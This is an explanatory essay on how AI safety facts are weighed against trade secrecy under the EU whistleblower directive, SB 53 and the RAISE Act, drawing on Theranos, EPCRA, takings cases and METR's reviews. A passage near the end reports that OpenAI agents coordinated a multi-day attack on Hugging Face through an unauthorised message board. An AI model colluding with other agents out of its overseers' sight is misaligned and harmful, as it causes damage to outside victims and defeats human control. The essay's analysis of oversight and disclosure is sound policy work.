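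The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects whistleblowers' jobs, and since August 2, 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but their motive doesn't matter. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without formally breaking them. A report to the authorities may include a trade secret if the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to think disclosing it is necessary to reveal the breach. The EU's AI Office has its own channel for such reports.

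Going public is protected under narrower conditions. Normally the insider must first have reported to the authorities, directly or after an internal report, and have seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The author of the memo, who writes in March about a model due in April, doesn't have that long. They would be protected in going public at once only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authorities would probably not deal with it, or that reporting to them would bring retaliation.

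Even then, the insider would have to show why the public needed the secret itself. In most cases the four governance facts would reveal the breach, so it would be hard to justify disclosing the training step as necessary. The protection is fairly strong for someone employed in an EU country that has properly adopted the directive into national law. It is doubtful for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer sells the same model in Europe, because a European rule against retaliation does little for someone an American company has fired under an American contract.

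## Judging a company's claim that a safety fact is a trade secret

When an official asks a company about an insider's report, the company may answer that the facts are proprietary. Judges, auditors and reporters hear the same answer. "Proprietary" has no fixed legal meaning and could refer to trade secrecy, a contract, legal privilege or the danger of publishing the facts. It therefore helps to ask the company which of these it means, and to ask about individual sentences instead of whole documents.

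### Questions to put to the company

If the company is claiming trade secrecy, the questions are similar to those in the insider's sorting test. But the company can explain what competitors would do with a fact, which the insider has to guess. The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | An answer that supports the claim | An answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which elements of the definition does this sentence meet, and how? | "Eleven people can open the file, and the method halved our testing costs" | "All our internal documents are confidential" |
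| Who could use the fact, and for what? | "A competitor with a similar model could skip two months of experiments" | "Journalists would take it out of context" |
| Has a competitor, or the company itself, already published it? | A dated search of papers and safety reports that found nothing | "Nobody has officially confirmed it" |
| Would a narrower redaction protect the secret? | "No, because any description of the result gives away the method" | "We would rather remove the whole section" |

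Suppose the company in the invented memo claims that disclosing its cut in testing from four weeks to five days would reveal an "accelerated evaluation process". To answer the second question, the company must say what a competitor could copy. If it has a faster method, it can show that method to an auditor in confidence, and the public version can include the two durations but leave out the method. If the testers ran fewer tests, the company has no method to protect.

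The fourth question works best when the company has to propose the alternative wording, because it knows what it is trying to hide. If it refuses, the questioner can draft a sentence and ask which words the company objects to.

When a company refuses to explain why a fact is a trade secret, how much the refusal counts against its claim depends on who asked. Explaining why a training step is valuable reveals part of the step, so the company may have a good reason not to answer a reporter. It has much less reason to refuse a judge who offers to read the disputed passage in private. A regulator with the power to inspect records usually doesn't have to decide whether something is a trade secret before looking, because sharing it with officials in confidence doesn't end its protection. Auditors normally see only what their contract with the company allows, so before they start, they should secure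 the right to tell readers if the company removed something important.

### Trade secret claims at Theranos

Claims made by Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, would have been hard to defend against these questions. The company said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, but two employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw that its own device gave unreliable results. Theranos ran most of its tests on machines from other makers, such as Siemens.

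Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two former Theranos employees, spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, and in 2015 the company's lawyers accused them of disclosing trade secrets. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. In *Bad Blood* (2018), Carreyrou recounts that the lawyers also cited trade secrets when he asked how many tests the company ran on its own device.

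A competitor could probably have done little with the fact that Theranos used Siemens machines, since Siemens would sell them to any laboratory. Theranos did have something to protect, because its engineers had modified some of the machines to work with small, diluted samples. A narrower redaction would have removed the details of the modifications and kept the sentence "Most tests run on other makers' machines."

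The unreliable results are slightly harder to judge. Knowledge of failure can be a trade secret, and a competitor considering investing in fingertip tests could have saved a lot of money by learning that Theranos had not made them work. But much of that value existed only because Theranos had told everyone the tests worked. A judge in 2015 could not have known this without seeing the laboratory's records.

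Federal inspectors did see them, and in January 2016 concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its device. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Theranos's trade secret claims are easy to judge in hindsight because its main technology didn't work. The leading AI companies have working models, so more of their claims will be sound, and an official can't dismiss them by citing Theranos.

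### The redaction rules in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both let the company make the first decision about what to redact. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a company may redact its safety framework and the transparency report it must publish with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

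The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The RAISE Act, in the version published by the New York State Senate, has the same rules in nearly the same words. Its requirements for the framework itself are somewhat stricter, because a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

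Neither law requires a company to show the full text to anyone. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have made unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and required an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The amendment replaced the whole article and left out both safeguards. California also dropped audits, which a draft of SB 53 would have required from 2030, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

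An attorney general who suspects an improper redaction still has one way to get the full text. Both laws allow redactions only if they are necessary, so a document with unnecessary ones arguably doesn't comply. The attorney general can sue a large developer over such a document for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York, and could then demand the unredacted version as evidence. Nobody else can sue to enforce these rules. But the attorney general would first need a reason for suspicion, and a redaction with a plausible justification doesn't provide one.

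An insider who knows what the company redacted could report it. California protects some of these reports, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York law omits whistleblower protections.

The states receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The right to redact applies to documents that a company publishes, so on its face it doesn't cover the summaries. Both laws also exempt them from public records requests.

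But a company can withhold a lot without redacting anything, because the public transparency report only has to summarize risk assessments and their results. If the company leaves out a test, readers see no redaction and get no justification to dispute. The bans on materially misleading statements offer some protection, but a reader would have to know about the missing test to complain.

This problem has already come up in a voluntary review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. The risk report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, but gave only summaries of the results. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave out the full results.

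### Hattingh's criticism and what the final laws adopted

Hattingh made two main objections to the state bills in September 2025. The first was that nobody had to test a company's claim that something was a trade secret, so a company could redact anything it had even a poor argument for. The second was that the bills put no public-interest limit on trade secrecy, so a valid claim could still hide what the public most needed to know.

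Hattingh did not think the existing safeguards would help much. The bills required companies to justify redactions but did not say what counted as a sufficient justification. Officials in every state except California could request the full text, but they didn't have to, and the bills did not explain what they could do after reading it. The Illinois and Michigan bills required auditors to check redactions as part of a much broader job, and he doubted that private auditors chosen by the company would have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secret law.

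His first remedy was an exception that would stop a company from invoking trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact that information on other grounds, such as public safety, and lawmakers could expressly exempt things like model weights. His second remedy was to have the attorney general review the company's redactions and its reasons for them. If the attorney general disagreed, the company could defend itself or suggest another way to disclose the substance, and would then publish the corrected version.

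| Safeguard | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company describes and justifies each redaction | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| The company keeps the unredacted information | For five years | For five years |
| Officials can request the full text | No specific right | No specific right, though the new office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks |
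| A set procedure for contesting redactions | No; the attorney general would have to sue | No; the attorney general would have to sue |
| A public-interest limit on trade secrecy | No | No |

So the final laws adopted neither remedy, and New York's law gives officials less access than the draft Hattingh criticised. The state's new office could narrow the gap by making companies submit their frameworks, but the relevant clause doesn't specify whether the office would get the unredacted versions.

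Hattingh argues that the exception would not burden companies much. Unless someone contested a redaction, the exception would apply only when the company itself concluded that the secret was indispensable to informing the public, that no other wording would do, and that no other ground for redaction applied. This also weakens the exception, because a company would seldom reach that conclusion against its own interests. Hattingh accepts that without a review the exception might change few redactions.

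A company could object that the exception goes too far, because publishing a secret gives it to every competitor permanently, when letting an expert examine it and report the conclusion might have been enough. This objection has some merit for a training recipe, and the words "reasonably inform" can be read to allow an expert's summary. It is weak for a skipped test, which should not meet the ordinary definition of a trade secret and so should not need the exception.

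### A procedure for contesting claims

Companies in other industries already have to defend their trade secret claims. Hattingh points to several states' rules on fracking and to federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which let members of the public challenge these claims. The federal rules are in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which makes companies report hazardous chemicals at their sites.

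A company may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical, and must give its general class instead. It sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the identity and a written explanation. The explanation has to show that the company has kept the identity confidential, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that competitors couldn't readily discover the identity by reverse engineering. A challenge then goes as follows:

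1. Anyone may petition the EPA to disclose the identity.
2. The EPA has 30 days to decide whether the company's explanation would be sufficient if it were true.
3. If it would be, the company has another 30 days to supply detailed evidence. If it wouldn't be, the company has 30 days to appeal or, with good cause, to amend it.
4. The EPA decides whether the claim is valid, and the losing side can go to court.

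The Act set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous trade secret claim. It also lets a doctor obtain a chemical's identity when a patient's treatment depends on it, normally under a confidentiality agreement.

Under the same approach, the company in the memo would publish the statement "a late training step made the model less honest" and file the details with the state. A researcher who thought this too vague could ask the state to review it. The company would have to explain how a competitor could use a fuller description, and the reviewer could order it to publish more than the original statement but less than the full details.

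Speed would be a problem because an AI company can finish its tests and release a model before the first 30 days are over, whereas a chemical may stay in the same tank for years. Competitors might also file petitions to extract each other's secrets, so reviewers would need enough technical knowledge to see what a rival could learn from a harmless-looking sentence. To deal with the delay, a version for AI could give the regulator the full text at once and use the slower procedure only for publication.

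### Why early promises of secrecy matter

Hattingh ranks the exception above the review, even though the exception might change few redactions, because companies would then know what to expect. Trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking property for public use without just compensation. If a state forces a company to publish a secret, the company can claim that the state has taken its property. The claim's success will probably depend on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy.

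In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether disclosing a company's safety data could be a taking of its property. Monsanto had given the EPA data on the health and environmental effects of its pesticides, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose much of it. The Court ruled that Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because federal law then expressly protected data that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 law, because it knew the EPA could disclose it. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because the government had not promised to keep that data secret.

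The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law. A government that promised secrecy can therefore sometimes still disclose the information, but it may have to compensate the company.

In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the federal appeals court for New England went further. Massachusetts had passed a law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce public health risks. Although nobody had promised the companies secrecy, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. It struck down the Massachusetts law. Hattingh finds this ironic because the report that motivated one of the AI bills had cited the tobacco industry's secrecy as a failure to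 avoid.

The danger for AI is that companies will come to expect lasting secrecy for information they can redact today. Suppose a company redacts a testing method from its 2026 report, as SB 53 allows, and California decides in 2029 to require publication of such methods. The company could argue that it had invested in the method while the law protected it. It would have a weaker argument about a method it developed after the change. New York may have slightly more freedom to require disclosure later, because the RAISE Act gives companies notice that the new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. That notice is much weaker than a clause stating that safety can outweigh trade secrecy.

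Some laws limit trade secret protection for health and safety information. According to Hattingh, California's Public Resources Code exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks can require disclosure of information that bears on public health even if it is a trade secret. Governments can also offer a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, to companies that agree to disclose. A proposed federal law on AI liability would do this, and would let participating companies redact only trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety.

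The takings cases give more reason for caution about publishing trade secrets than about showing them to officials. A secret that only a regulator sees keeps most of its value, so confidential access to the full text would raise a smaller constitutional problem. If a fact isn't a trade secret, the company has no property right in it under these cases, so a state that orders a company to disclose a skipped test should not owe it compensation for the embarrassment.

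### Two outside reviews of company evidence

Two reviews by METR in 2026 show that separating safety facts from trade secrets can have very different results when a company cooperates. Both involved private records at a leading AI company. Outsiders learned in detail what had happened in the first case, but in the second they got a conclusion without most of the best evidence.

The first concerned the attack on Hugging Face. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk reported that OpenAI's AI agents had used a shared message board, which nobody had authorised, to coordinate an attack lasting several days. OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found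 only one important new piece of information in OpenAI's report and little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture, but was astonished by how much the outside investigators revealed.

A competitor learns very little about how to train a better agent from knowing that the agents used a message board. The investigators had to explain events, which they could do by describing what the agents wrote and did, without describing how OpenAI had built them. OpenAI also had less to gain from silence, because the attack was already public and had an outside victim.

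The second review was the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data included measurements from training, the computing power used for each kind of training, unreleased models' test scores and forecasts for a future model. METR could publish its estimate that the pace of research had roughly doubled, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 3 times. It could also report finding no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

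Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could help its rivals, which directly answers the question of who could use it. This reason is believable, since a rival that knew how Anthropic divided its computing power between kinds of training might well change its own plans. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't publish, and presents deep access for outside evaluators as the alternative.

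METR's published estimate was useful even without the evidence behind it. Cotra compared it with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anyone else could make the same comparison, and they wouldn't learn how to train a model from it.

Readers who wanted to know whether the acceleration would continue were worse off. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside experts couldn't offer a different interpretation of evidence they hadn't seen. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

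*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because the accounting rules are public. But the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is still young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply. METR's staff had to use their judgment to interpret the evidence, and outsiders most need to check that judgment.

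An evaluator that depends on a company for future access has some reason not to fight over redactions. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Nothing suggests that METR gave way improperly, but a regulator with a legal right to the records would not face this pressure.

Other reviews fall between the two. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and discussed what Anthropic had removed for the public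 version. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a check.

These few reviews suggest that companies can usually release a conclusion, and that the evidence is easier to release when it describes what a model or a manager did. Evidence that measures the company's own research is much harder to release. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then see the evidence and question METR's interpretation of it, while competitors would still see only the public version unless someone leaked the rest.
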